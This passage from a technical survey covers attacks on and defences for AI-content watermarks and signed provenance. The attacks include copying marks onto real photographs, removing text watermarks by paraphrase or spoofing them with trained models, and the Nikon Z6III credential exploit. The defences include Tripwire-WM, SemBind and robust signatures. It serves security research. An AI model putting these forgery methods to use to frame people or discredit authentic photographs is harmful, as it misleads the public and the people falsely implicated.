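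Across four open-source schemes and four collections of photographs and AI images, the detectors accepted 97.4 percent of these forgeries on average, compared with 11.3 percent for averaging. The mean PSNR was 32.9 dB. The detectors' thresholds were lenient, allowing a 5 percent false positive rate. For a 40-bit message, that means 26 bits must match, whereas a rate of one in a million would require 35, or 87.5 percent. For three of the schemes, the forged messages had 95 to 99 percent of their bits correct, so many would probably pass the stricter test too. For the fourth, DWT-DCT, they had 88 percent correct, and the stricter test would reject many of them.

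Dong and colleagues also attacked the watermark that Amazon uses for its image generator. Amazon's own detector accepted 99 to 100 percent of the forgeries, including those made from ordinary photographs, usually at its highest confidence level. Averaging succeeded 28 to 42 percent of the time and produced visibly worse pictures. These results are stronger evidence than the open-source tests because Amazon had not published the algorithm and chose the detector's threshold itself. But the attack relies on the company using the same mark while the attacker collects pictures. Varying the message by user or date would make it much harder to find 5,000 matching examples.

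### Planting with one marked picture

The NeurIPS attack needs only one. Its designers trained a neural network, the preference model, on pairs consisting of an ordinary photograph and the same photograph with artificial waves, lines or noise. The network gives each picture a score R, and training pushes up the probability it assigns to the clean version x⁺ over the spoiled version x⁻:

P(x⁺ preferred) = exp(R(x⁺)) / (exp(R(x⁺)) + exp(R(x⁻)))

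The attacker trains a model on examples that contain no real watermarks, then alters a marked picture to raise the model's score for it. The difference between the marked picture and the altered one is an estimate of the mark, which the attacker can add to any other picture. This is the copy attack of 2000 with a learned filter. The same procedure also removes marks. It reduced bit accuracy to between 49 and 64 percent for three of the schemes and to 82 percent for CIN, with a PSNR of 31.2 dB.

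The next table shows the share of message bits that the detector read correctly from forged pictures. Each method extracted watermarks from 100 test pictures and added them to 100 others, except in the last column, where the attacker could use the embedder to watermark a plain grey picture and copy the resulting mark.

| Watermark | Averaging 100 marked pictures | Preference model, one marked picture | Grey picture through the embedder |
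|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MBRS | 91% | 83% | 80% |
| Video Seal | 59% | 83% | 83% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 61% | 54% |
| Mean PSNR | 26.2 dB | 31.3 dB | 52.9 dB |

These figures don't translate directly into acceptance rates. MBRS messages have 256 bits, so 83 percent means about 212 correct bits, where chance would give 128, give or take 8. That many matches are very unlikely by chance, so a detector that tests only whether the mark is present would probably accept the image. But 44 wrong bits may be too many if identifying a user requires the exact message. Framing a particular user can therefore be harder than making a photograph look AI-made.

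Video Seal was vulnerable to both removal and planting. Its embedder adapts the mark to each picture, which defeats averaging, but its decoder largely ignores the picture and accepts a mark copied from another one. TrustMark's decoder depends on the picture as well as the mark, which may explain why nobody in this comparison could plant its mark reliably. TrustMark was still easy to remove, so resistance to planting doesn't imply resistance to removal.

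### Planting with a substitute generator

The preference model cannot copy a semantic watermark, which affects the layout of the whole picture. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), from a group at Ruhr University Bochum, presents a way to do so. The attacker inverts one marked picture using a substitute diffusion model, which can differ from the one that made the picture. This gives an estimate of the starting noise, along with the mark.

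In a reprompting attack, the attacker generates a new picture from this noise with any prompt. The result can falsely implicate a company or user in a harmful image, but since it is AI-made, it doesn't discredit a real photograph. An imprinting attack starts from a real photograph and gradually changes its hidden representation until inversion gives noise similar to that of the marked picture. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), which reproduces the reprompting attack, reports that imprinting takes roughly a hundred times as much computation. It also describes a newer attack, Plug-and-Plant, which avoids this gradual search by regenerating the picture. Its planted watermarks reportedly had detection rates of up to 100 percent.

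Imprinting changes a photograph more than the pixel-based attacks do. In the Bochum group's tests on the FLUX.1 generator, the mark was accepted in 66 percent of cases after 50 steps of adjustment, with a PSNR of about 22 dB, and in 95 percent after 150 steps, with a PSNR of about 20 dB. PSNR can exaggerate the visible damage because small shifts in the image lower it sharply. An example in Ruhr University Bochum's *Semantic Watermarks for AI Image Recognition Can Be Easily Manipulated* shows only slight blurring and displaced edges. Someone who sees only the altered picture might notice nothing, but the photographer could show the differences by producing the original.

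Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, examined when such attacks can work. They treat the attacker's inversion as a lossy copy of the marked noise and derive a lower limit on its error:

D_min(R) ≥ D_irr + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I_pen))

D_min is the smallest error the attacker can achieve, R is the amount of information the attacker can use, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The mismatch between the two generators adds an error D_irr and wastes I_pen of that information. As R grows, the last term shrinks towards zero but D_irr remains, so more computing can't produce a perfect copy with the wrong generator.

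But a forged mark only has to pass the detector. Lee and colleagues tested imprinting on 100 photographs, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the substitute model. The table shows the share of forgeries that the detector accepted after 100 steps, at a false positive rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and one in a thousand for the other schemes.

| Generator under attack | Tree-Ring | RingID | HSTR | Gaussian Shading |
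|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (same as substitute) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SDXL | 83% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 73% | 85% | 14% | 97% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 63% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| FLUX.1 | 14% | 1% | 0% | 88% |

A mismatch therefore protects some schemes well but barely protects Gaussian Shading, even at the stricter false positive rate. The errors Lee and colleagues measured help explain why. For Gaussian Shading on SDXL, the mean squared error between the true starting noise and the substitute's estimate was 1.24, compared with 0.43 when the right generator did the inversion. If both sets of noise have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the expected error is 2(1 − r), so 1.24 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. A detector that pools thousands of noise values can still read a message from such a poor copy.

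The theorem limits the quality of a forgery but does not make forgery infeasible. Lee and colleagues consider attackers who have the same generator as the company less typical of real threats. That depends on which generator the company uses, because anyone can download an open-weight model and attack a service that runs it. A newer substitute can also work well against an older generator. With Stable Diffusion 3 as the substitute, reprompting succeeded against Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 97 percent of Tree-Ring marks and 99 percent of Gaussian Shading marks. The error that remains in a forgery may still help a company recognise it.

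### Marks in the choice of tokens

*On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Müller, Lukovnikov et al., April 2026) extended this work to autoregressive generators. The researchers tested three token-based schemes and BitMark, which marks individual bits instead of whole tokens. They set the false positive rate at 1 percent and planted marks on photographs from the COCO collection.

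Token watermarks were easy to remove and hard to plant. One removal attack converts the image into tokens with an unrelated encoder, replaces each token with a close neighbour and decodes the result. This pushed the median image below the detection threshold for all three schemes, although fidelity to the original was low, with a PSNR of only 20 to 22 dB. Planting generally failed unless the attacker had the detector's exact encoder, and even that wasn't always enough. The detector has to recover the intended tokens, so small errors that turn one token into another make a watermark easier to remove and harder to plant.

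BitMark makes neighbouring bits alternate slightly more often than usual. A large picture contains so many of these bits that this weak preference adds up to very strong statistical evidence. Ordinary regeneration left at least 99 percent of the marks detectable. An attacker who knew the encoder and the marking rule could erase them all with a PSNR of 46 dB, but that assumes an unusually well-informed attacker.

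Planting a watermark was much easier. With one marked picture and an unrelated encoder, the first attack succeeded on 88 percent of photographs at 31.6 dB using the best encoder, and on an average of 59 percent using the others. A second attack added a faint regular pattern that triggered the detector. It succeeded on 72 percent of photographs at 37.5 dB, or 91 percent at 29.8 dB. The researchers had to query the detector to find suitable patterns, but could then reuse them on any photograph without further queries.

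A stricter threshold would block many of these forgeries, because a picture straight from the generator gives far stronger evidence of the watermark than most forged ones do. But BitMark is also meant to identify pictures from other models that have trained on marked images, so that AI companies can leave such pictures out of their training data. After a model had trained on a set in which a tenth of the images were marked, its pictures gave a p-value of about 0.0002, which is weaker evidence than the forged pictures typically gave. A threshold loose enough to accept that model's pictures would therefore also accept the typical forgery.

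Müller and colleagues suggest that photographers could plant BitMark on authentic pictures so that AI companies filter them out as synthetic and don't train on them. If many photographers did this, AI marks would become common on real photographs without anyone trying to discredit them, and finding a mark would be weaker evidence that a picture was AI-made.

### Text watermarks

An attacker can try to remove a text watermark by asking another language model to rewrite the passage. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this method with four more specialised attacks across six watermarks, three families of language models and three sets of prompts. They set the detectors to a false positive rate of 1 percent and separately counted the attacks that removed the watermark while keeping an automatic quality score of at least 3.

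On prompts from C4, a collection of web text, plain rewriting removed between 67 and 100 percent of detected marks, depending on the watermark and model. Between 40 and 85 percent of all texts both lost a detected mark and passed the quality check. The lowest figure is partly due to a weak detector, which had found the mark in only 55 percent of those texts before the attack. In tests of an open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models, an attack that edits individual tokens removed 186 of 191 detected marks, but only 49 of the resulting texts passed the quality check. Plain rewriting removed slightly fewer marks, 178 of 192, but 170 of the resulting texts passed.

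To plant a watermark, an attacker must learn which words it favours. The same study tested two methods of doing this against KGW, the green-list scheme that the image-token marks are based on. With 100 texts in each of four settings, one method got 98 to 100 percent accepted, though only 47 to 64 percent also had acceptable quality. The other got no more than 1 percent accepted. The successful method could query the marked model and see its token scores, while the failed one worked from collected samples, so this difference in access may explain the gap more than the design of the methods does.

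A later attack needs neither scores nor the detector. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, trained small language models to paraphrase in the style of a marked model, using 100 pairs of unmarked texts and the marked model's rewrites of them. For each token, training gives a reward

r = c · log(P_marked / P_human)

where the two probabilities come from a reference model that has read either the marked rewrite or the original. The weight c is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest next token. It is close to zero where only one word fits, such as a number, and larger where several adjectives or verbs would do. Removing this weight lowered the success rate against one watermark from 56.5 to 35.5 percent. A second reward keeps the meaning close to that of both texts.

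Huang and colleagues tested the attack on 400 texts for each of six watermarks. They counted a success only if the detector accepted the paraphrase as watermarked and its meaning stayed close to the original. Using a model with four billion parameters, the attack succeeded 52 to 62 percent of the time against five watermarks and 36 percent against the sixth, PMark. Its largest advantage was against PF, where it reached 62 percent and an older method trained on 10,000 pairs reached 6 percent. Against KGW, the older method did almost as well, at 57 percent to the new attack's 58. The PMark result is less certain because the older method scored about 20 percent there with every attacking model, and some of those acceptances may have been false positives.

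Planting a watermark on text requires changing the words, so an attacker can't mark a leaked memo invisibly, as they could a photograph. Anyone with an earlier copy can compare the wording. These attacks are better suited to blaming a company's model for a text it never wrote.

### Using the genuine embedder

All these attacks imitate a mark, whereas the trivial edit described in the Microsoft study makes an editing tool add a real one. Access to an embedder helps a lot even when the attacker wants to copy the mark to another picture, as the grey-picture test shows. The test recovered Video Seal's mark as accurately as the preference model did, with about 1/145 of the squared error in the forged picture.

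A secret key doesn't stop someone from planting a watermark on an authentic photograph by submitting it to the watermarking tool. The detector has to accept any mark the tool adds, because otherwise it would reject the tool's legitimate output. Cryptography can make it infeasible to produce an acceptable mark without the key, but it can't make the tool refuse a real photograph, because the key contains no information about where a picture came from. This isn't forgery in the cryptographic sense, which means producing a valid signature on something the key's holder never signed, because here the holder did sign. Watermarks exist largely because nobody can reliably recognise authentic photographs, so the tool can't reliably refuse to mark them.

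An AI image tool could leave small edits unmarked, but a small edit can remove a weapon from someone's hand. It could mark only pictures it generates from scratch, using a scheme such as Stable Signature, which has no separate embedder for photographs. AI-edited pictures would then carry no mark, and attackers could still copy the mark from generated pictures onto photographs. WMCopier planted Stable Signature's mark on at least 99.8 percent of the pictures in every collection tested.

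The mark on the uploaded photograph is also accurate in a narrow sense, because an AI tool did edit the file. The error is reading "edited with AI" as "this never happened". The watermark's payload can distinguish edited pictures from generated ones, but that helps only if the tool records the difference correctly and the checking site shows it.

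## Can a watermark reveal that it has been forged?

The forgeries in the previous section succeed because the detector checks only the watermark, not what the picture shows. A watermark pattern in the starting noise therefore remains valid when an attacker moves it to another picture.

An attacker can forge a watermark without being able to recognise it. Two newer schemes, the PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading++, are cryptographically undetectable, which means that nobody without the key can efficiently tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, however many they collect. This defeats averaging, but an attacker can still copy the mark by inverting a single picture. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked both schemes in *Reject and Report*, using the company's own generator as the substitute. The detectors accepted 92 to 97 percent of reprompted forgeries, which are new pictures generated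 from the copied noise, and 99 to 100 percent of imprinted forgeries, which are existing photographs altered to carry that noise.

A stricter threshold doesn't help much either. *SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that everyday edits and forgeries both show up as errors in the recovered noise, so a detector that tolerates more of one also tolerates more of the other.

### Tying the mark to the content

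SemBind makes the mark depend on what the picture shows. The company first generates an unmarked picture from the user's prompt, and a neural network turns that picture into a code. The network is trained so that pictures from the same prompt get similar codes, while pictures from different prompts get codes that differ in about half their bits. The company uses the code to choose which signs to reverse in the marked noise. To check a picture, the verifier computes the picture's code and uses it to undo the reversals. If the content has changed, the code is wrong and the mark comes out garbled.

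In tests by Zhang and colleagues with the company's own generator, this reduced the acceptance of imprinted forgeries from 100 percent to 2 percent for Tree-Ring, 7 percent for Gaussian Shading, 25 percent for PRC and 49 percent for Gaussian Shading++. Much of this variation is probably due to how many signs the code was set to control. For Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, it controlled every sign, so the wrong code corrupted about half of them and left almost nothing to read. For PRC and Gaussian Shading++, it controlled only half of the signs, so the wrong code corrupted about a quarter, which error correction can sometimes repair. Zhang and colleagues describe this setting as a trade-off with robustness. Even with the code controlling only half of the signs, detection of blurred PRC pictures fell from 100 to 86 percent.

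When SemBind rejects a forgery, the result is the same as for any unmarked photograph. Wang and colleagues object that the company then can't tell how often people attack its watermark or which of its pictures they copy from, so it has no reason to investigate, change its keys or warn platforms. They call a scheme forgery-evident if it both rejects forgeries and reports them.

### A record in the magnitudes

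Their own scheme, Tripwire-WM, uses a part of the initial noise that PRC and Gaussian Shading++ don't use. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, this noise (the initial latent) consists of 16,384 random numbers, each with a sign and a magnitude. The two watermarks use only the signs. Tripwire-WM keeps the signs unchanged and writes a commitment, which is a hidden record of what the picture shows, into the magnitudes. The company's system does this in six steps.

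1. It gives the picture a serial number, which it never reuses, and encodes the number in the signs.
2. From the serial number and a secret key, it computes a reference magnitude for each position. It generates a draft picture from these magnitudes and the signs.
3. A hashing network, trained in much the same way as SemBind's, reduces the draft to 128 bits.
4. An error-correcting code spreads the 128 bits over all 16,384 positions, and a keyed stream of random bits scrambles the result.
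5. Where the scrambled bit is 0, the reference magnitude stays as it is. Where the bit is 1, the system replaces the magnitude a with its mirror image in the distribution.
6. It generates the final picture from the signs and the new magnitudes.

The draft is necessary because the record has to describe a picture that doesn't exist yet. The mirror image is

Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

where F(a) is the share of magnitudes in ordinary noise that are smaller than a. A magnitude of 0.13, at the 10th percentile, becomes 1.64, at the 90th. Swapping percentiles at random leaves the overall distribution unchanged, and Wang and colleagues prove that the marked pictures remain undetectable if the underlying watermark is. The proof inherits any weakness in that watermark, and they cite recent work that found some in PRC at practical settings.

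To check a picture, the verifier recovers the noise, reads the serial number from the signs and recomputes the reference magnitudes. It compares these with the recovered magnitudes to find which ones the system flipped, which gives the 128 bits. It then runs the hashing network on the picture and compares the two sets of bits. Imprinting and reprompting copy the magnitudes along with the signs, so a forged picture contains a record of the picture the attacker copied from.

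The comparison score is a log-likelihood ratio. If bit j differs between a draft and its final picture with probability p_j, agreement adds log(2(1 − p_j)) to the score and disagreement adds log(2p_j). For a bit that differs 5 percent of the time, agreement adds 0.64 and disagreement subtracts 2.30. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.5 percent of genuine pairs pass. At that threshold, about 1.4 percent of unrelated pairs also pass.

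| Verdict | What the verifier finds | Accepts the mark | Alerts the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | A valid serial number and a record that fits the picture | Yes | No |
| Forged | A valid serial number, but a record of something else or magnitudes that the owner didn't write | No | Yes |
| Unverified | A valid serial number and the owner's magnitudes, but a record too damaged to read | No | No |
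| Unwatermarked | No valid serial number | No | No |

The "unverified" verdict is meant for genuine pictures after heavy processing, but attackers could try to get it for forgeries by keeping the signs and replacing the magnitudes. Without a defence, the verifier left up to 95 percent of such forgeries unverified. When it can't read the record, the verifier therefore also checks whether the recovered magnitudes correlate with the average of each reference magnitude and its mirror image. Magnitudes that came from the owner should still do so, because the average is the same whichever of the two the system wrote. This check reduced the unverified share to at most 2.4 percent, except when attackers flipped half of the magnitudes, which left 13.6 percent unverified. Of the forgeries with flipped magnitudes, about 26 percent raised no alert, but the verifier accepted only 0.6 percent.

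### Forgeries caught and missed

Other defences leave the watermark unchanged and look for anomalies in the recovered noise. Lee, Zhang and colleagues, who derived the limit on forgery error described in the previous section, proposed two. G-Cos measures how much the noise differs overall from the noise the owner would have used, and L-SPD compares local patterns. A third detector, PGID-F, refines the recovered noise and reports a forgery if the watermark then disappears. Wang and colleagues compared all three with SemBind and their own scheme. The table shows percentages for the PRC watermark, with prompts from COCO captions and forgeries made with the company's own generator.

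| Defence | Genuine pictures accepted | Blurred genuine pictures reported as forged | Reprompted forgeries accepted | Reprompted forgeries reported | Imprinted forgeries accepted | Imprinted forgeries reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | no reports | 95.6 | no reports | 99 | no reports |
| SemBind | 100 | no reports | 16.9 | no reports | 17 | no reports |
| G-Cos | 99.3 | 96.8 | 72.9 | 24.0 | 97 | 3 |
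| L-SPD | 99.8 | 0.2 | 83.2 | 13.7 | 100 | 0 |
| PGID-F | 93.8 | 82.9 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 81 | 19 |
| Tripwire-WM | 99.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 94.3 | 0 | 100 |

Blurring a genuine picture disturbs the noise more than a forgery made with the right generator does, so G-Cos flags the wrong pictures. L-SPD rarely raises a false alarm but misses most forgeries. With Gaussian Shading++, SemBind accepted 46 percent of reprompted forgeries and 55 percent of imprinted ones. Tripwire-WM accepted 1.8 percent of the reprompted forgeries and none of the imprinted ones, while still accepting 99 percent of genuine pictures. SemBind's figures depend on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that it accepted 50 percent of reprompted forgeries with PRC and 25 percent with Gaussian Shading++.

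Each imprinting figure comes from only 100 forgeries, so the zero is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3 percent. Tripwire-WM also did worse on a second collection of prompts, which were less like those used to train its hashing network, accepting 11 to 13 percent of reprompted forgeries made with the company's generator. Most of its errors involved similar content, with the rate rising from 4 percent for the least similar tenth of prompt pairs to about 25 percent for the most similar tenth.

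Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the hashing network can tell a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, and a real attacker can exploit this. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph of a police officer hitting a man could generate a picture of the same kind of scene and copy its mark onto the photograph. The record would then fit the photograph. The imprinting test did not include attackers who deliberately matched the two pictures, so we can infer little about this case from its perfect score.

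If one in 1,000 marked pictures sent for checking is a reprompted forgery, a million pictures would produce about 940 correct alerts and 4,000 false ones at the rates in the table. A correct verdict of "forged" shows that someone moved the mark, but not whether the picture now carrying it is a real photograph or a new AI image.

The serial number leads the company to the picture that the attacker copied from. The triangle test similarly showed Alice which photographs Eve had stolen, because Eve had planted residue from them along with the fingerprint. That residue was accidental, and Eve could dilute it by copying from more photographs. Tripwire-WM deliberately puts identifying information into every picture, so copying from just one is enough to reveal the source. Alice could run her test herself, using her own photographs, but a photographer has to rely on the AI company or a service the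 company trusts.

### What has to stay secret

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has neither the watermark key nor the hashing network and can't submit pictures to the verifier. The attacker may know everything else, including the generator's weights and the hashing network's training procedure. An attacker who had the key could write a matching record for any content.

The network is harder to protect than the key because an attacker can approximate it. It combines three publicly available image encoders, which are networks that summarise a picture's content. Wang and colleagues attacked it by changing each colour value in a reprompted forgery by at most 2 of 255 levels, to bring the picture's summary closer to that of the source picture. The verifier accepted at most 9.2 percent of forgeries when the attacker guessed one of the three encoders, even with larger changes allowed.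 It accepted 60 percent when the attacker knew all three encoders and 83 percent when the attacker had the network itself.

They reply that a company could choose secretly from dozens of encoders or train its own. They also tried lightly cleaning each picture with a diffusion model and flagging it if its 128 bits changed too much. This stopped every forgery in the test, but the attackers hadn't designed their changes to survive the cleaning, and others have defeated similar defences.

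If anyone can query the verifier, an attacker may be able to use an oracle attack instead of stealing the network. Wang and colleagues conclude that a public verifier would have to limit queries. The California law that Young and colleagues describe requires AI providers to offer a public detection tool, so a company can't simply keep its verifier private. A per-user limit would slow an attacker, but someone with many accounts could get around it.

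### Checking without a secret

Digital signatures avoid this problem, because anyone can check them without the private key. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2025) describes a simple way to put a signature inside a picture. The signer halves every colour value, rounds it down and signs the result, then stores the signature in the last bit of each original value, which the halving discarded. No value changes by more than 1, so the PSNR stays above 48 dB. However much attackers study the detector, they can't mark a visibly different picture without the private key. But ordinary JPEG compression destroys the signature.

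*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) offers two levels of checking. The generator derives a pattern from the prompt, the settings and a secret key, and adds it to the initial latent. In score mode, the verifier uses only public information to recover the noise and measure how well it matches the pattern. Accept mode also requires a receipt containing a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the producer followed the embedding rules without revealing the key. The receipt includes a hash of the exact pixels, so it can't be reused for another image.

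Ko and Kim gave attackers full access to the detectors and let them change each colour value by at most 2 levels. Score mode accepted 76 percent of the forgeries, while the six other watermarks in the test accepted all of them. Score mode still detected 94 of 100 pictures after strong JPEG compression and 87 after cropping. Accept mode accepted no forgeries, but it also rejects a genuine picture after any change to its pixels.

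Score mode also accepted less than 1 percent of imprinted forgeries, but this is weak evidence because the attackers had copied marks from Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading images. The test doesn't show whether they could copy PP-Mark's own marks.

Ko and Kim concede that an ordinary signature on the picture's hash is simpler and sufficient if people trust the signer and care only about exact copies. PP-Mark adds evidence that the signer embedded a watermark. The check covers 32 of 1,000 recorded positions. If 125 positions are wrong, the check misses all of them 1.3 percent of the time, and a dishonest producer who could prepare many versions might keep trying until one passed. The security theorem excludes this by assuming that the picture and its record are fixed before the check selects its positions. Each receipt takes an estimated 17 seconds to produce, occupies 2.81 megabytes, and must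 remain available wherever someone checks the picture.

*Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a scheme that uses no secrets. An author's public identifier and the prompt determine the starting noise, and anyone can regenerate the picture to test a claim of authorship. A forger who tries to claim somebody else's picture has a very small chance of finding settings that reproduce it. The scheme is less effective at protecting people from being blamed for pictures they didn't make. Without a secret, the calculation can't show who ran the generator, so an attacker could run it under another person's identifier.

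### Surviving edits and refusing forgeries

Suppose a chatbot's long answer about a medicine includes the sentence "Do not take these tablets with alcohol", and someone deletes "not". A watermark that survives light editing will survive this change, so the company's mark will appear on dangerous advice that its model never gave. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, concludes more generally that no single detector can be both robust and unforgeable, if unforgeability means that nobody without the key can produce marked content that the model did not output word for word.

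The survey suggests using one watermark with two algorithms: a robust one to detect AI content and a strict one to attribute it to a particular model. PP-Mark has two modes with a similar division. This only works if people use each algorithm for its intended purpose. A newspaper would be using the wrong one if it relied on the robust test to report that the company's model wrote the dangerous sentence.

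*CLUE-MARK* (2024) separately proves that a reliable watermark can't be both undetectable and perfectly robust. A watermark is perfectly robust here if no efficient attacker can find a picture of equal quality that gives a different reading. This standard is very demanding because the new picture need not show the same thing as the original. The result therefore still allows undetectable marks that survive particular edits.

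Another way out is to weaken the definition of unforgeability, so that an attacker may mark content close to something the model produced but nothing far from it. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, prove that this is possible for text. Their generator writes in blocks of fixed length and hides in each block a signature for the one before it. With an ordinary signature, changing a single bit of a block would make the check fail. Lin and colleagues instead sign h(y), a short summary of block y made with a property-preserving hash. Given this summary and another block z, anyone can work out whether y and z differ in more than a set number of places. The verifier accepts z if

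the signature on h(y) is valid, and h(y) and h(z) show that y and z are close.

To forge a mark on a distant text, an attacker would have to break either the ordinary signature, by signing a new summary, or the hash, by finding a distant text that passes as close to the original. Both are infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The proof covers only substitutions. Inserting a word shifts the rest of its block, so the block may no longer count as close. The version that anyone can check tolerates a smaller share of changes than the version with a secret verification key, and that share shrinks towards zero as blocks get longer. In both versions, the last block has no signature of its own, so an attacker can change its text as long as the verifier can still read the signature hidden in it.

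Deleting "not" may therefore defeat the check, but replacing it with another word of the same length in the code might not defeat it. Lin and colleagues deal with such cases by letting the verifier reconstruct what the model wrote from the altered block and the signed summary, so a reader can see that the original sentence warned against alcohol. As with Tripwire-WM's serial number, the copied signal can be traced to its source, but here anyone with the public key can trace it.

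Images are harder because the measure of similarity has to match what people see. Fairoze and colleagues prove that a robust, unforgeable and publicly checkable image watermark is possible if someone can build a suitable embedding. This is a short numerical description that stays similar under ordinary edits and that attackers can't match with a different image. The signer would sign the description and hide it in the image along with the signature. Storage is one obstacle, because a standard compact signature takes 384 to 512 bits and the TrustMark watermark holds at most about 200. The image could instead hold a reference to a database.

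The embeddings are the larger obstacle. One of the best, SSCD, scored 0.986 at telling altered copies from different pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 levels, its score fell to 0.057, meaning it usually rated two different pictures as more alike than a picture and its altered copy. Apple had a similar problem in 2021 with NeuralHash, which it designed to recognise images of child abuse on users' devices. The model was on those devices, so researchers could study it and soon found ways to make different pictures match. Tripwire-WM's hashing network has the same weakness when attackers know it, so it must stay secret.

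Lin and colleagues suggest replacing the embedding with a property-preserving hash of the pixels. This would rule out such collisions, but existing versions may be too slow or cumbersome to use. The hash would also measure closeness in pixel values, so a picture of a man holding a gun would be very close to the same picture with the gun painted out, while a slightly cropped copy may be far from the original.

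## What do signed provenance records prove, and what if they contradict a watermark?

Each Content Credential matches only the exact file that someone signed, so checking it doesn't require deciding how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. But the signer may be mistaken or dishonest, and the same picture may carry a watermark that indicates a different origin.

### What the signature covers

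Suppose a camera signs the photograph of the police officer as the photographer takes it. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) describes what the manifest contains. The camera builds the manifest, and a reader's software checks it, roughly as follows.

1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA defines 20 standard kinds, and two of them are compulsory. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited".
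2. The other compulsory assertion, the hard binding, holds a hash of the file's content. The reader's software computes the hash again, and the two match only if the content is unchanged.
3. The camera ties the assertions together in a claim and signs the claim with its private key. The reader's software checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. A certificate links that public key to the signer. The software trusts the certificate if it leads back to a certificate authority on a trust list. C2PA maintains the official list.
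5. A time-stamping authority can add a signed statement that the file and its manifest existed at a certain time, which keeps the credential valid after the certificate expires. If the camera has no internet connection, software can add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid.

If the photographer then crops the picture in compatible software, the software signs a new manifest for the cropped file and lists the original as its "parent ingredient". It also checks the original's manifest and records the result. A reader can then trace the picture back to the camera, but only if every tool along the way kept a record.

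A valid credential shows that the record is intact, that it belongs to this file and that its signer is on a trust list. It does not show that the record's statements are true.

### What an attacker can still do

Changing the date in the manifest breaks the signature, and painting out the officer's baton changes the hash. Attaching the camera's manifest to a different picture also fails, because the hash won't match. *C2PA Security Considerations*, which covers version 2.0 of the standard, treats all three attacks as detectable, assuming that the attacker can use signing software like any other customer but doesn't have anyone's private key.

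None of this stops someone from deleting the whole manifest. To make it recoverable, the signer can keep a copy in an online repository and hide the copy's identifier in the picture as a watermark. Anyone who finds the stripped picture can then use the watermark to fetch the manifest. If there is no watermark, software can search for the manifest by the picture's content. This search may also match similar pictures, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

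This remedy is vulnerable to planting. Someone who copies the watermark onto another picture also copies the identifier, so the repository returns a genuine record of the wrong picture. A thumbnail in the record would let a reader notice the mismatch. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an alliance that Adobe and others founded in 2019 to promote signed provenance, has signing software that adds thumbnails by default, according to its *Settings reference*.

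A false statement can get a valid signature if the signer lies or if an attacker feeds misleading input to an honest signer's device. C2PA gives the example of a camera pointed at a high-definition television showing an event. The camera correctly signs what came through its lens, and viewers wrongly conclude that the photographer was at the event.

*Photo news*, a heise online column on the Nikon case, argues that photographing a screen is not enough to make a convincing forgery, because a credential can also record who took the picture, when and where. A photograph of the US president "taken" in a German village would convince nobody. But a forger can carry a screen to the right place, and many readers will see only that the credential is valid. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a screen. This check deals with what is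 in front of the lens, but a picture can also enter a camera through its memory card.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced firmware version 2.00 for its Z6III camera. The firmware included an "Authenticity Service" that added Content Credentials to photographs, intended to make them more credible. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken.

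PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes the test. Horshack had two Z6IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. He used the other to take a raw photograph of a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" and then moved the memory card to the signing camera. That camera's multiple-exposure mode combines several shots into one picture and lets the user choose a stored raw file as the first. Horshack chose the other camera's file and took the second shot with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing visible, so the result was the other camera's picture with the signing camera's credential. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it.

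He later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. This time he converted the image data into Nikon's raw format, rather than photographing a screen, and inserted it into a raw file from the second Z6III. The signing camera treated the result as a photograph. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* says a raw file from any camera would work, but both tests that PetaPixel describes used a second Z6III. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* adds that Horshack planned to release his conversion program as open-source software. Anyone with a suitable camera could then have repeated the forgery without his skill.

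Horshack used the genuine signing device, without breaking the cryptography or learning the camera's private key. Similarly, the attacker in the Microsoft study uses a genuine AI tool to put a watermark on a real photograph. In both cases the signature or watermark is authentic, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it.

PetaPixel suggested that the camera could refuse unsigned files in this mode, and Horshack suggested that it could leave multiple exposures unsigned. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The suspension kept new users from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing images until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate.

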